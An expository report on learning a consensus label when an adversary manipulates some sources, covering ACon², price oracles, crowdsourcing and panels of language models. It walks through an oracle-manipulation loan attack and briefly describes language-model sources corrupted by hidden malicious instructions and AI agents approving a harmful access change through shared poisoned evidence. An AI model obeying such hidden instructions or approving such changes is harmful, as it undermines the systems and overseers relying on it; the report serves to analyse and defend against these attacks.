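# Learning a consensus label from several sources when some are manipulated

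## The problem: several label sources, some of them manipulated

A learner that cannot observe the right answer to a question can collect answers from several sources and combine them. Researchers do this with human annotators who label images, sensors that measure the same temperature, markets that price the same asset, and increasingly, panels of language models that score the same text. Combining answers is easy to justify when no source is manipulated, but the problem becomes harder when an adversary controls some of the sources and the learner does not know which ones.

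Suppose three markets that trade ether, a cryptocurrency, for US dollars quote prices of 1000, 1001 and 1200 at the same moment. A lending service needs a price, and it knows that an adversary has manipulated at most one of the three. It cannot tell from the quotes alone which market, if any, was manipulated. The most natural explanation is that the adversary raised the third quote and ether is worth about 1000 dollars. But the third market could also be honest and slow to adjust, with no manipulation anywhere, or the adversary could have lowered the first quote to 1000 while the two honest markets differ by 199 dollars. The service can rule out this last explanation only if it already knows that honest markets always differ by less than 199 dollars.

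The three quotes come from *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022), the paper that formalised the problem. In its example, the quote of 1200 is not manipulated. Traders buy ether where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive (arbitrage) until the markets settle at 1066, 1070 and 1068, around a common price of 1068. The adversary acts only after this, selling ether on the third market until the quote there falls to 800.

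Park and colleagues wanted to protect programs that run on blockchains. Every computer in a blockchain network must get the same result from the same program, so the computers cannot each look up a price. Instead, a program called an oracle supplies one price to all of them, and anyone who can distort that price can exploit every program that relies on it. Suppose ether trades at 400 dollars and a lending service allows a customer who deposits 375 ether to borrow 100,000 dollars. An attacker spends 2 million dollars on ether in the market that the service uses as its oracle, which raises the price there to 1,733 dollars. The same deposit now secures a loan of about 433,000 dollars. The attacker takes the loan, sells the ether back for 2 million dollars, and keeps about 333,000 dollars more than the deposit would normally secure. An obvious defence is to use prices from several markets, and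 ACon² is an algorithm for combining those prices.

### Sources, honesty and the label the learner wants

A *label* is the value the learner wants for some item, such as a price, a category or a score. A *label source* is anything that supplies labels for the same quantity. K is the number of sources, which is 3 in the example.

The *consensus label* is the value the learner is trying to recover, which honest sources report give or take some noise. Despite its name, it need not match what the sources agree on. The learner usually cannot observe it. For example, no market displays the true dollar price of ether. The learner therefore has to assume that honest reports are close to the consensus label, and cannot confirm this by looking up the answer.

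An *honest source* is one that the adversary has not manipulated. It may still make ordinary mistakes, as a careful annotator might with a blurry photograph. The definitions concern what a source might send, whatever the reason, so a source can count as manipulated even if nobody there means harm. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) studies language models that answer questions from separate document collections, and it classes a model as corrupt if it follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. Park and colleagues treat a source that fails to report in the same way.

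### What the adversary may do

A *β-Byzantine adversary* may change the data of at most β of the K sources in any way. Park and colleagues write the adversary at time t as a function e_t that takes the inputs from all K sources and returns them with the inputs of at most β sources altered. The labels of those sources then follow from the altered inputs. In a market, for instance, the adversary moves the quote by making a large trade.

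This definition rules out very little. Because there is a new function at every time step, the adversary can choose different sources each time. It might manipulate the third market today and the first market tomorrow, so that over a month every market has been bad at some point, although never more than one at once. A learner that blacklists every source it has caught being manipulated would eventually have no sources left. Because one function acts on all the inputs together, the adversary can also make the manipulated sources agree on the same false label. It can also do nothing, so a long clean record doesn't prove that a source is safe.

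The learner knows β. It does not know which sources the adversary has chosen, or whether the adversary has used its full allowance. The ratio β/K is the *corrupted fraction*. (Several papers write α for this quantity; here α always has the different meaning given below.)

The adversary also cannot change the consensus label. In the formal model, a source's label depends on the inputs after the adversary has altered them, while the consensus label depends on the original inputs. For example, a trade that distorts one market's quote for ether does not change ether's value. In real markets, the separation can be less clear because manipulating one source can also affect others. When an attacker manipulated the price of a minor token called INV on one exchange in April 2022, the price of ether there fell from 9.37 INV to 0.17. Ten seconds later in the data that Park and colleagues collected,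 arbitrage had lowered the price on a second exchange from 9.18 INV to 5.30.

Dubey and colleagues give the adversary less freedom by assuming that the same sources stay corrupt throughout, and their method exploits this to produce smaller answer sets. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) analyses two kinds of adversary for sources that supply whole datasets. The *fixed-set* adversary controls a group of sources that does not depend on the data. The *flexible-set* adversary inspects all the datasets before choosing which to corrupt, and is strictly stronger because it can remove the honest datasets that would have helped the learner most.

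The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which is about computer systems whose faulty components send conflicting information to different places. The paper describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who "may do anything they wish." Lamport later explained that he had wanted a nationality that would offend no readers. According to the survey *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), researchers went on to study the same threat model extensively in statistics, and began studying its consequences for machine learning much more recently.

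The generals must agree with each other, and a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. A single learner that collects every label in one place, such as the lending service, does not have to reach agreement with other learners, so the requirement that more than two-thirds of the generals be loyal does not apply to it.

### Three tasks that share this setting

Papers on this subject use similar language for three tasks that produce different things.

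The simplest task is to output one label for one item. Given price quotes of $1000, $1001 and $1200, the learner returns a single price. It succeeds if that price equals the consensus label, or is within a stated distance of it, no matter what the manipulated sources report. A typical answer is the median, $1001. But a single number doesn't show how reliable it is, since the median can be $1001 whether the other two quotes are one dollar away or hundreds.

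A learner can instead output a *prediction set*, which is a set of candidate labels built to contain the right one with a stated frequency. When the label is a price, the set is usually an interval. The *miscoverage rate*, α, is how often the set fails to contain the right label. If the target is α = 0.1, the learner succeeds when its intervals contain the consensus price at least 90% of the time, even under the worst manipulation that β allows. The intervals should also be small, since one from zero to infinity would always contain the price but be useless. Dubey and colleagues give an example with categories in place of prices. Sixteen language models, at most two of them corrupt, score copper, wood, glass and rubber as answers to a question about which dry material conducts electricity. A good method returns a set containing only copper, while a cruder method with the same protection returns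 copper and wood. The guarantee applies to questions on average, so a method can meet its target and still return a set that leaves out the right label for a particular question.

Training a classifier is a different task. In the setting of Konstantinov and colleagues, each source provides a dataset of labelled examples, the adversary rewrites some of the datasets, and the learner uses what it receives to train one model. The model then labels new items without further input from the sources. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's expected error on clean data is at most ε above that of the best model the learner could have chosen, where δ and ε are small numbers fixed in advance. The learner does not have to recover the correct label for any training example or find out which sources were corrupt. It can succeed even when many training labels are wrong, as long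 as they don't lead it to learn the wrong rule.

In Byzantine-robust distributed training, many machines jointly train one model by sending gradients, which are vectors that indicate how to adjust the model's parameters. Corrupt machines repeatedly send false gradients during training. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) helped develop this field. In this report's problem, the corruption reaches the learner through the sources' data and labels instead, and the two single-item tasks may have no shared model to train.

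### Why averaging fails

Averaging is a sensible way to combine numbers when nobody is manipulating them. In the example without manipulation, arbitrage moves the price to almost exactly 1067, the mean of 1000, 1001 and 1200, so the mean is a better estimate than the median, 1001.

The mean gives every source unlimited influence. If one of K sources changes its report by some amount, the mean moves by that amount divided by K, so the adversary can cause any error it wants by exaggerating K times as much. If the third market quotes 12,000, the mean jumps to 4,667 while the median stays at 1001. Adding more honest sources forces the adversary to exaggerate more but does not limit the damage. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of language models that act as judges, shows formally that the bias of the mean has no upper bound, however large the panel. This result applies in full only where reports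 have no upper limit. On a scale from 1 to 10, one corrupt judge out of five can move the mean by at most 1.8 points, which is often enough to change a verdict.

Discarding absurd values does not solve the problem either, because a few corrupt machines can do significant harm with moderate values that are hard to detect, as Yin and colleagues point out. In Dubey and colleagues' study, the sources are language models that score possible answers, with lower scores for more plausible ones. The learner averages the models' scores and keeps every answer whose average is below a cutoff, which it sets beforehand using questions with known answers. Corrupt models can report low scores on those questions, which lowers the cutoff, and then report high scores for the correct answer to a new question, which raises its average above the cutoff. In the experiments, plain averaging missed the correct answer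 far more often than the target allowed.

### Why random noise is the weaker threat

Sources that make random mistakes do limited harm because their mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose that nine annotators answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. Six are honest, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. If the other three guess at random, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. If they instead collude and always give the wrong answer, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time, because two mistakes among the honest annotators are then enough to change the result. Lamport and colleagues similarly observed that a few traitors can change a majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. They added that neither decision could then be called bad, but this doesn't hold when the question has a right answer.

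*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys what happens when a classifier is trained on labels that each flip with some probability η below one half. A classifier whose true error rate is r disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)r. With η = 0.3, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 32% of the labels, and one that is wrong 20% of the time disagrees with 38%. The noise raises both rates, but the better classifier still has the lower one, so the learner can find it with enough data, even when η is close to one half.

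Diochnos shows that if chance decides which examples an adversary may touch, and the adversary may change only their labels, the task requires no more data than under random flips. If the adversary can also alter the inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the adversary can tamper with a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a target error of 5%, that is fewer than one example in twenty. If the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, even a fairly modest budget may be enough to make standard training produce a catastrophically bad classifier. A β-Byzantine adversary can both alter inputs and choose its targets within the sources it controls.

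## Checking that the sources report the same thing and err independently

If the adversary controls at most β of the K sources, at least K − β are honest, and the learner relies entirely on those. It can fail even without an adversary if the honest sources all measure the wrong quantity or all make the same mistake. Park and colleagues exclude these cases with two assumptions. In both, x is the inputs of all K sources at one moment (for markets, their past prices), y_k is the label from source k, and y is the consensus label.

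The first assumption is a *shared label distribution*:

p(y_k | x) = p(y | x) for every source k.

Someone who knew all the inputs would make the same forecast for source k's label as for the consensus label, though the two labels can still differ in any given case.

The second is *conditional independence given the input*:

p(y_1, …, y_K, y | x) = p(y | x) · p(y_1 | x) · … · p(y_K | x).

Once the inputs are known, one source's label gives no further information about the other sources' labels or the consensus label. Both assumptions describe the sources before any manipulation.

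### Honest sources with an offset

The learner needs the first assumption because it never observes the consensus label. It does observe each source's labels, so it can adjust that source's prediction set until the set contains, say, 99% of them. If the source's labels and the consensus label have the same distribution, the set also contains the consensus label 99% of the time.

Suppose that three thermometers, which nobody has manipulated, hang in direct sunlight and read 2 degrees too high. The air is at 20 degrees, and each thermometer's prediction set is the interval from 21.5 to 22.5. These intervals contain almost every reading but never the true temperature. ACon² combines them into a *consensus set*, which holds every label that appears in at least K − β of the K prediction sets. Here the consensus set is also 21.5 to 22.5. The learner cannot detect the error from the readings, because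 the thermometers agree.

If only one thermometer hangs in the sun, the intervals from the other two still overlap around 20 degrees, and a learner with β = 1 finds the right answer. But this learner can tolerate only one bad source, and the biased thermometer already is one. An adversary can therefore make the method fail by manipulating just one of the other two.

Strictly speaking, ordinary noise breaks the first assumption too. If a market's quote equals the consensus price plus random error, the quote varies more than the price. This rarely causes harm, because the price tends to lie nearer the middle of the interval, so an interval wide enough for the noisy quote will usually contain the price even more often. An offset is worse because it moves the whole interval away from the right label.

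### Independence given the input, or given the true label

The second assumption fails if honest sources copy one another. Suppose five websites report whether a bill has passed, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. The majority is then wrong less than 1% of the time. If four of the sites instead republish the fifth, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as the fifth site alone.

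Crowdsourcing research, which studies how to combine labels from many annotators, usually starts from a different independence assumption. In the standard Dawid–Skene model, for example, the annotators' labels are independent given the *true label*:

p(y_1, …, y_K | y) = p(y_1 | y) · … · p(y_K | y).

Neither of the two assumptions implies the other. Suppose a learner sees only a thumbnail, too small to tell whether the animal in it is a cat or a dog, and each is equally likely. Two annotators see the full-size photograph, and each names the right animal 90% of the time, independently of the other given the animal. From the thumbnail alone, each annotator has a 50% chance of saying "cat", which matches the chance that the animal is a cat, so the shared label distribution holds. If the annotators were also independent given the thumbnail, both would say "cat" 25% of the time. They actually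 do so 41% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1), so independence fails, because both are responding to the same animal.

If both annotators say "cat", then under the crowdsourcing assumption the probability that the animal is a cat rises from 50% to about 99%. *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives the general rule that each source supporting a label multiplies the odds that the label is correct by how many times more often that source supports correct labels than incorrect ones. Here that factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for each annotator, so even odds become 81 to 1. Under the assumption of Park and colleagues, the probability would stay at 50%, because the annotators' labels carry no information about the consensus label beyond what is already in x.

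The assumption about the input can also hold when the crowdsourcing assumption fails. Suppose that half of all photographs are clear, half are too blurred to identify, and two annotators see exactly what the learner sees. Both annotators are always right about clear photographs, and each tosses a coin for blurred ones, so their labels are independent given the photograph. But among photographs of cats, each annotator is wrong 25% of the time and both are wrong 12.5% of the time, because all their errors fall on the blurred photographs. If their errors were independent given the true label, both would be wrong only 6.25% of the time.

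Two language models can be independent given the input even if one is an exact copy of the other. Developers can run many models so that each always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. The question then determines both models' answers and leaves no randomness for them to share, so the independence assumption holds trivially. The demanding assumption is then the shared label distribution, because a model whose answer never varies can match the distribution of the right answer only by always being right.

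### The guarantee does not require independence

Park and colleagues list both assumptions as conditions of Theorem 1, their guarantee for the consensus set, but the proof in their appendix uses only the shared label distribution. The consensus set can miss the consensus label only if at least one honest source's prediction set misses it. By a *union bound*, the probability of that is at most the sum of the honest sources' miss rates, whether or not the misses are independent.

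For instance, if two honest sources each miss 1% of the time, the probability that at least one of them misses is at most 2%. It is 2% if their misses never coincide and 1% if one source copies the other. The bound therefore still holds when sources copy each other, but it is looser.

Conditional independence would not improve the bound either. Apart from random choices inside the algorithm, x and the past data determine all K prediction sets, and the learner tests every set against the same consensus label. Independence between the sources' labels therefore does not affect whether their sets miss that label together.

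A learner that combines prediction sets in this way can therefore tolerate honest sources that copy one another, as long as each source's miss rate is controlled and the adversary cannot manipulate the source they copy. Copying can mislead a learner that counts votes on single labels, because it treats each copied vote as additional evidence.

### How manipulation reaches honest sources

The proof needs one condition that Park and colleagues leave implicit. Their model defines the consensus label from the original inputs, but at one point the proof treats it as depending on the manipulated ones. The argument still works if manipulating some sources leaves the label distributions of the others unchanged. If it doesn't, the adversary controls more than β sources in practice.

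The predictors need similar protection. In the earlier example, three markets quote 1066, 1070 and 1068 dollars, and the adversary pushes the third quote down to 800. If each market's predictor uses only that market's past prices, the first two intervals stay near 1066 and 1070, and the consensus set stays there too because a label needs two votes. If every predictor instead forecasts from the average of all three quotes, the manipulation lowers that average to about 979 and all three intervals move there. Raising the vote threshold does not help, because the intervals all agree.

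Park and colleagues build each market's interval from that market's prices alone, but they say the method also works with inputs from all sources. Using all the inputs is reasonable for the guarantee they prove, which concerns the average miss rate over a long period. Their algorithm widens a source's interval after a miss, so a brief failure has little effect on the average. But an attacker may need only one false price, at the moment of taking out a loan. A learner that must be accurate at single moments should keep the sources' predictors separate.

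Sources are harder to keep separate when they are language models that read each other's answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* describes how corrupt agents in such a network may lead their neighbours to wrong conclusions, and proposes that each agent filter the messages it receives before revising its answer. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that agents built on language models are more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional agents. This scepticism makes a false message less likely to spread, but a guarantee against β corrupt sources requires that it not spread at all. A simple precaution is to collect every model's label before any model sees the others' labels.

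Even models that never communicate may depend on the same documents. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers several AI agents that must approve changes to a computer system. One proposed change would give an account write access to a live system that it could previously only read. Every agent receives the same evidence, follows the voting rules and signs its own vote, yet together they approve a change that violates the system's security rules. An adversary who can alter the shared evidence doesn't need to corrupt any of the agents. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about a later paper by the same two researchers, gives the example of three coding agents that approve a harmful change because they share the same cached monitoring data and instruction file. By Vaughan's account, the later paper found on a benchmark of 120 tasks that reviewers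 with shared dependencies become a single point of failure.

### How well markets satisfy the assumptions

In markets, arbitrage enforces the shared label distribution only approximately. Traders stop when the price gap no longer covers their transaction fees, so prices end up close but not equal. Over a year of data on ether, the consensus intervals that Park and colleagues computed averaged about 40 dollars long, which they consider reasonable given these fees.

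Traders also need time to act. After the attack on the INV token, three exchanges quoted ether at 4.60, 5.30 and 9.00 INV for at least 20 seconds. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in such periods, but argue that manipulation is rare enough to have a negligible effect on the long-run miss rate. That is fair for the long-run rate, but the failures are concentrated during attacks.

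Park and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether all the markets share an offset. The true price is unknown, so they score their intervals against the median of the markets' own quotes. If every quote were 2% too high, the median would be too, and the intervals would appear just as accurate.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, and from 349 models on about 12,000 questions from the public leaderboard of HuggingFace, a site that hosts open models.

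| Leaderboard | Matching answers when both models are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

Two models that both err can match more often than random answers would, even with no connection between them, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that a question has three wrong options and that every model that errs picks the most tempting one 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. Two models that err independently would then match about 59% of the time, close to the Helm average. The results are therefore strong evidence that mistakes don't scatter evenly, but they don't show that the models are dependent given the question. This distinction matters little to a learner that counts votes, because wrong votes collect on the tempting answer in both cases.

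A tempting wrong answer is a less plausible explanation for the agreement between some pairs of models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so a practitioner might have chosen them for diversity and in effect had only one source.

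Choosing models from different companies reduces their overlap only modestly. On Helm, a shared developer raised the matching rate by only about 2 percentage points after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8. More accurate models also overlapped more. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. The study covers only models available by mid-2025, but this pattern gives little reason to expect that better models will err more independently.

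Sources built to differ can also make the same mistakes. Wang trained neural networks to sort scientific papers by topic, and varied how each network grouped the papers within a topic. The labels that three such networks agreed on were 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than those from three networks that differed only in their random starting points. Yet on Cora, one of the three datasets, the networks agreed on 96% of the papers outside the training set, and 16% of those unanimous labels were wrong. Each network therefore labeled at least 81% of the papers correctly. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong about fewer than 1% of the papers, but they agreed on a wrong label for 15%. Wang does not claim that the networks err independently, and notes that they share both their data and their training process.

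Human annotators may be more varied than language models. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. This is only indirect evidence about errors, because creative tasks have no wrong answers. Human annotators will also share mistakes if they follow the same instructions or struggle with the same blurred photographs.

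### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair for an offset is to widen every source's interval. Park and colleagues replace an interval with midpoint m and half-length d by

[m − (d + v), m + (d + v)],

where v is a margin that the practitioner chooses. If an honest source's offset is at most v, the wider interval contains the consensus label whenever the original would have contained the source's own label. Park and colleagues used v = 0 for ether priced in dollars, where traders are active. For the thinly traded INV token, they set v to the gap between the highest and lowest quotes at the first moment in their data. That choice works only if nobody was manipulating the prices at that moment and the gap is typical.

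A margin makes every interval longer by 2v and can also hide an attack. When too few prediction sets overlap, the consensus set is empty, which is a sign that an assumption has failed. Ten seconds after the INV attack, the three intervals did not overlap, but two were only 0.11 INV apart. Widening each interval by another 0.06 on both sides would have made those two overlap. The learner would then have got a narrow interval around 5.08 instead of an empty set, while the third exchange was still quoting 9.00.

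Park and colleagues also suggest assuming only that the divergence between each honest source's label distribution and the consensus label's distribution is at most ρ. One such divergence is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of labels. If this distance is at most ρ, a set that misses the source's label with probability α_k misses the consensus label with probability at most α_k + ρ. Over K sources, the total bound grows by Kρ.

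To keep the same overall target, the learner must allow each source's set to miss less often. With three sources and a target of 10%, each set may normally miss 3.3% of the time. If ρ is 2%, each may miss only 1.3% of the time, which requires larger sets. If ρ exceeds 3.3%, this argument no longer shows that the target is met. Park and colleagues point out that ρ is also difficult to estimate because the distribution of the consensus label is unknown.

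Disagreement between the sources is a partial substitute. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) treat the possible truths as all the mixtures of the labelers' distributions. They prove that, for a fixed distribution of inputs, the largest total variation distance within this set equals the highest rate at which any two labelers disagree. The practitioner can estimate this rate from past data and use it as ρ if the consensus label's distribution is such a mixture. The thermometers in the sun don't meet this condition, because the truth lies outside every mixture of their readings even though they almost never disagree.

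For vote counting, He and Yu propose an allowance e for honest mistakes, separate from the limit β on manipulated sources. They define e as the smallest number for which the probability that more than e honest sources support the same false answer is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, a false answer gets at most β + e votes, and the learner can require more than that. With ten sources, β = 2 and e = 3, an answer needs six votes. If both manipulated sources vote against the right answer, all six must come from the eight honest sources, so the learner reaches no decision if more than two honest sources err or abstain.

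Adding copies of the same model does not reduce the need for this allowance. He and Yu prove that if a group of identical models is large enough to win the vote, the probability of a wrong decision is at least the probability that the whole group makes the same mistake. If a flaw makes all the copies misread a policy together 2% of the time, the failure rate is at least 2%, whether there are five copies or fifty. They also prove that no rule based only on votes and identities can guarantee a correct decision unless something limits how often honest sources err together, because the same votes could come from sources that are all right or all wrong.

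### Checks on past data

A practitioner can look for offsets by computing the average difference between each pair of sources on items both have labelled. A difference that keeps the same sign month after month suggests an offset, and its size suggests a margin v. For prices, it also helps to measure how long the gap between sources takes to return to normal after a sharp move, because the learner may do better to delay its answer during that period.

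Finding an offset that all the sources share requires some items with a trusted answer from outside the panel, such as photographs that an expert has checked. Another language model's answers are a poor substitute. When Kim and colleagues graded models against one model's answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

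The practitioner can use the same trusted items to measure how often the sources err together. For categories, the measure from that study is how often two sources give the same label when both are wrong. For numerical ratings, Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the typical correlation was about 0.65. This method can exaggerate the overlap, since any error in the human rating affects both models' differences.

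Comparing sources in pairs is not enough, as He and Yu point out. If three sources are each wrong half the time and every pair is statistically independent, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never, and the pairwise figures would be the same in both cases. The practitioner should therefore count how often a wrong label gets enough support to win the vote. Such events may be rare, and finding none in 300 items is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

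When the sources are programs, a practitioner can easily test for contamination by replaying past data with one source's inputs altered and checking whether any other source's output changes. It also helps to list each source's dependencies, such as its base model, data provider, search tool and instructions. If an adversary could corrupt several sources through one dependency, all of those sources count toward β.

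The practitioner should repeat these checks for different kinds of items. Venkatesh and colleagues show that labelers' disagreement can stay hidden until the inputs change. Suppose two doctors disagree about 40% of faint scans and agree about all the others. If 5% of past scans were faint, the doctors disagreed about only 2% of them overall, but they would disagree about 20% at a clinic where half the scans are faint. An adversary who can choose which items the learner must label may pick the kind on which honest sources err together, so the rate for the worst kind of item is a safer guide than the average.

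## Choosing how many manipulated sources to allow for

The learner needs a value for β before combining labels, because β determines how many sources must support a label. ACon² accepts a label that gets at least K − β votes. A source votes for a label by reporting it or by including it in a prediction set.

### How many votes a false label needs

At least K − β sources are honest, so a label that every honest source supports always passes. A higher threshold would not guarantee this, because the adversary may withhold all β of its votes.

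A false label can also pass. It needs K − β votes, and the adversary can supply up to β of them, so honest sources must supply at least K − 2β. If K is at most 2β, the adversary needs no honest votes and can insert any label.

| Sources (K) | Manipulated at most (β) | Votes required (K − β) | Honest votes a false label needs (K − 2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
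| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

With five sources and β = 1, a false label can be accepted only if at least three of the four honest sources support it, whereas with β = 2 the support of one honest source is enough. If up to e honest sources may make the same mistake, as He and Yu allow, K must be at least 2β + e + 1 to exclude the false label.

When the sources supply prediction sets, honest sources routinely vote for false labels, because an interval contains many prices besides the right one. Suppose two honest intervals run from 1060 to 1070 and from 1064 to 1074, and the adversary controls a third source. If that source supports no price in either interval, the consensus set is the overlap, 1064 to 1070. If it reports 1060 to 1074, the consensus set grows to that range. But the adversary cannot add a price of 800, because no honest interval contains it. Whenever K exceeds 2β, every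 label in the consensus set lies in at least one honest source's set.

### Why half the sources are too many

When K is at most 2β, no other voting rule can do better at returning a single label. Suppose that four sources label a photograph and the adversary controls at most two of them. Sources 1 and 2 report "cat", and sources 3 and 4 report "dog". The animal could be a cat, with the adversary controlling sources 3 and 4, or a dog, with the adversary controlling sources 1 and 2. The honest sources are right in both cases, but the learner receives the same reports, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one.

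Choosing at random does not help. If the learner answers "cat" with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first world and at least p in the second, so in at least one world it is wrong with probability at least one half. The same argument applies whenever K is at most 2β, because the sources can then be split into two groups of at most β each.

If K exceeds 2β and honest sources never err, a majority vote always gives the right label. The right label gets at least K − β votes, which is more than β, and a false label gets at most β.

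A learner that may return a set of labels can still include the true one in the four-source example. With β = 2, ACon² accepts both "cat" and "dog", so its set is correct in both worlds but doesn't identify the true label. The learner needs more information, such as its own observations, to choose between them. Trusted data can also help a learner train a classifier when most of its sources are corrupt.

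### Why the Byzantine generals need more than 3β

Participants who must agree among themselves face a harder problem. Lamport and colleagues showed this with three generals, one of whom is a traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which, so he must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander tells him to retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 says. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do different things.

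The result extends to larger armies. If 3m generals could withstand m traitors, then three generals could withstand one traitor by each playing the parts of up to m generals in the larger army. Since that is impossible, m traitors require at least 3m + 1 generals.

The traitor succeeds by telling different people different things, which doesn't help against a single learner. Lamport and colleagues also found that unforgeable signed messages remove the limit on traitors, because a lieutenant can then prove which order he received. The limit still applies if the generals only need to agree approximately.

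The stricter requirement applies again when several computers jointly act as the learner. In many price oracles, a network of computers called nodes collects prices and must agree on one. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, the network normally needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f corrupt ones. The nodes agree on 2f + 1 of the reported values and take the median, which is either honest or lies between two honest values.

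*DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reduces the requirement to 2f + 1 nodes by using a blockchain to put all messages in one order that every node sees. The network accepts the first group of f + 1 posted values that all lie within a chosen distance of each other. At least one value in the group is honest, so the group's mean or median is within that distance of an honest value. The group size f + 1 equals the ACon² threshold, K − β, when K = 2β + 1 and β = f.

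This saving depends on honest nodes reporting similar prices. Chakka and colleagues simulated the protocol on 30 days of bitcoin prices from seven exchanges, a period that included the collapse of the exchange FTX. The average price was about $19,605. A group formed in 93% of rounds when the allowed distance was $25, and in 99% when it was $53. When no group forms, the network needs 3f + 1 nodes again.

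Even when the participants reach agreement, the adversary can still have some influence over the result. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) cites a protocol by Stolz and Wattenhofer in which the agreed value may lie up to t places from the median of the honest values, where t is the largest number of corrupt participants allowed.

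### What a wrong β costs

The attack on the INV token shows how much the choice of β matters. For the moment of the attack, Park and colleagues computed prediction sets of 0.10 to 0.65 INV per ether for the manipulated exchange, and 8.91 to 9.45 and 8.51 to 9.51 for the other two. These three intervals give the following consensus set for each possible β.

| β | Votes required | Prices accepted |
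|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | None |
| 1 | 2 | 8.91 to 9.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 to 0.65 and 8.51 to 9.51 |
| 3 | 0 | Every price |

Overestimating the number of manipulated sources keeps the right price in the set but lets in more wrong ones. Park and colleagues suggest that a lending service value deposits at the lowest price in the set. An adversary who inserts a price of 0.10 could not use it to get an oversized loan against ether, but could make the service value every other customer's ether at almost nothing.

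If β is less than the number of manipulated sources, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may still look plausible. Suppose ether is worth 1066 dollars and three honest sources report the intervals 1060 to 1070, 1062 to 1072, and 1064 to 1074. An adversary controls two more sources, which both report 1071 to 1080. With β = 1, the learner accepts only prices that lie in at least four of the five intervals. The true price lies in only three, so the learner excludes it and returns the narrow interval from 1071 to 1072. With β = 2, three intervals are enough, and the learner accepts 1064 to 1070 and 1071 to 1074, the first of which contains the true price.

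### Estimating β

Park and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the learner knows β, but any estimate at least as high as the true value works, because an adversary who can manipulate at most one source also stays within a limit of two. They recommend ⌊K/2⌋, half the number of sources rounded down, reasoning that most sources are probably honest.

For odd K, this default is the largest β that satisfies K > 2β, but for even K it is one too large. If most of four sources are honest, at most one is manipulated, yet the default sets β = 2 and accepts any label with two votes. A false label is then accepted if it gets one manipulated vote and one honest vote, or two manipulated votes. Setting β = ⌊(K − 1)/2⌋ follows from the same assumption and avoids this problem. For four sources, it gives β = 1, so a label needs three votes, and a false label needs at least two of them from honest sources.

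Two sources are too few under either formula. The default formula gives β = 1 and accepts anything either source supports. During the INV attack, Park and colleagues' two-exchange version returned an interval from 0.10 to 9.45. The alternative gives β = 0 and accepts only what both sources support, so an adversary who controls one source can make the accepted set empty. With a single source, β = 0 and the learner has no protection. The one-exchange version followed the manipulated price to between 0.10 and 0.65.

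A practitioner who suspects that an adversary could manipulate two sources should therefore find at least five, which may be expensive. Park and colleagues estimated that running their three-market version entirely on the Ethereum blockchain would cost $96.80 per consensus set at February 2022 network fees. Each market accounted for about $31, so five markets would have cost about $158.

A practitioner who recruits sources at random from a large pool can estimate β from the fraction of the pool they believe is corrupted. Suppose that 10% of a crowdsourcing site's annotators are malicious and a practitioner picks seven at random. More than two of the seven will be malicious about 2.6% of the time, and more than three about 0.3% of the time. A practitioner who sets β = 3 must therefore add 0.3% to the learner's own failure rate.

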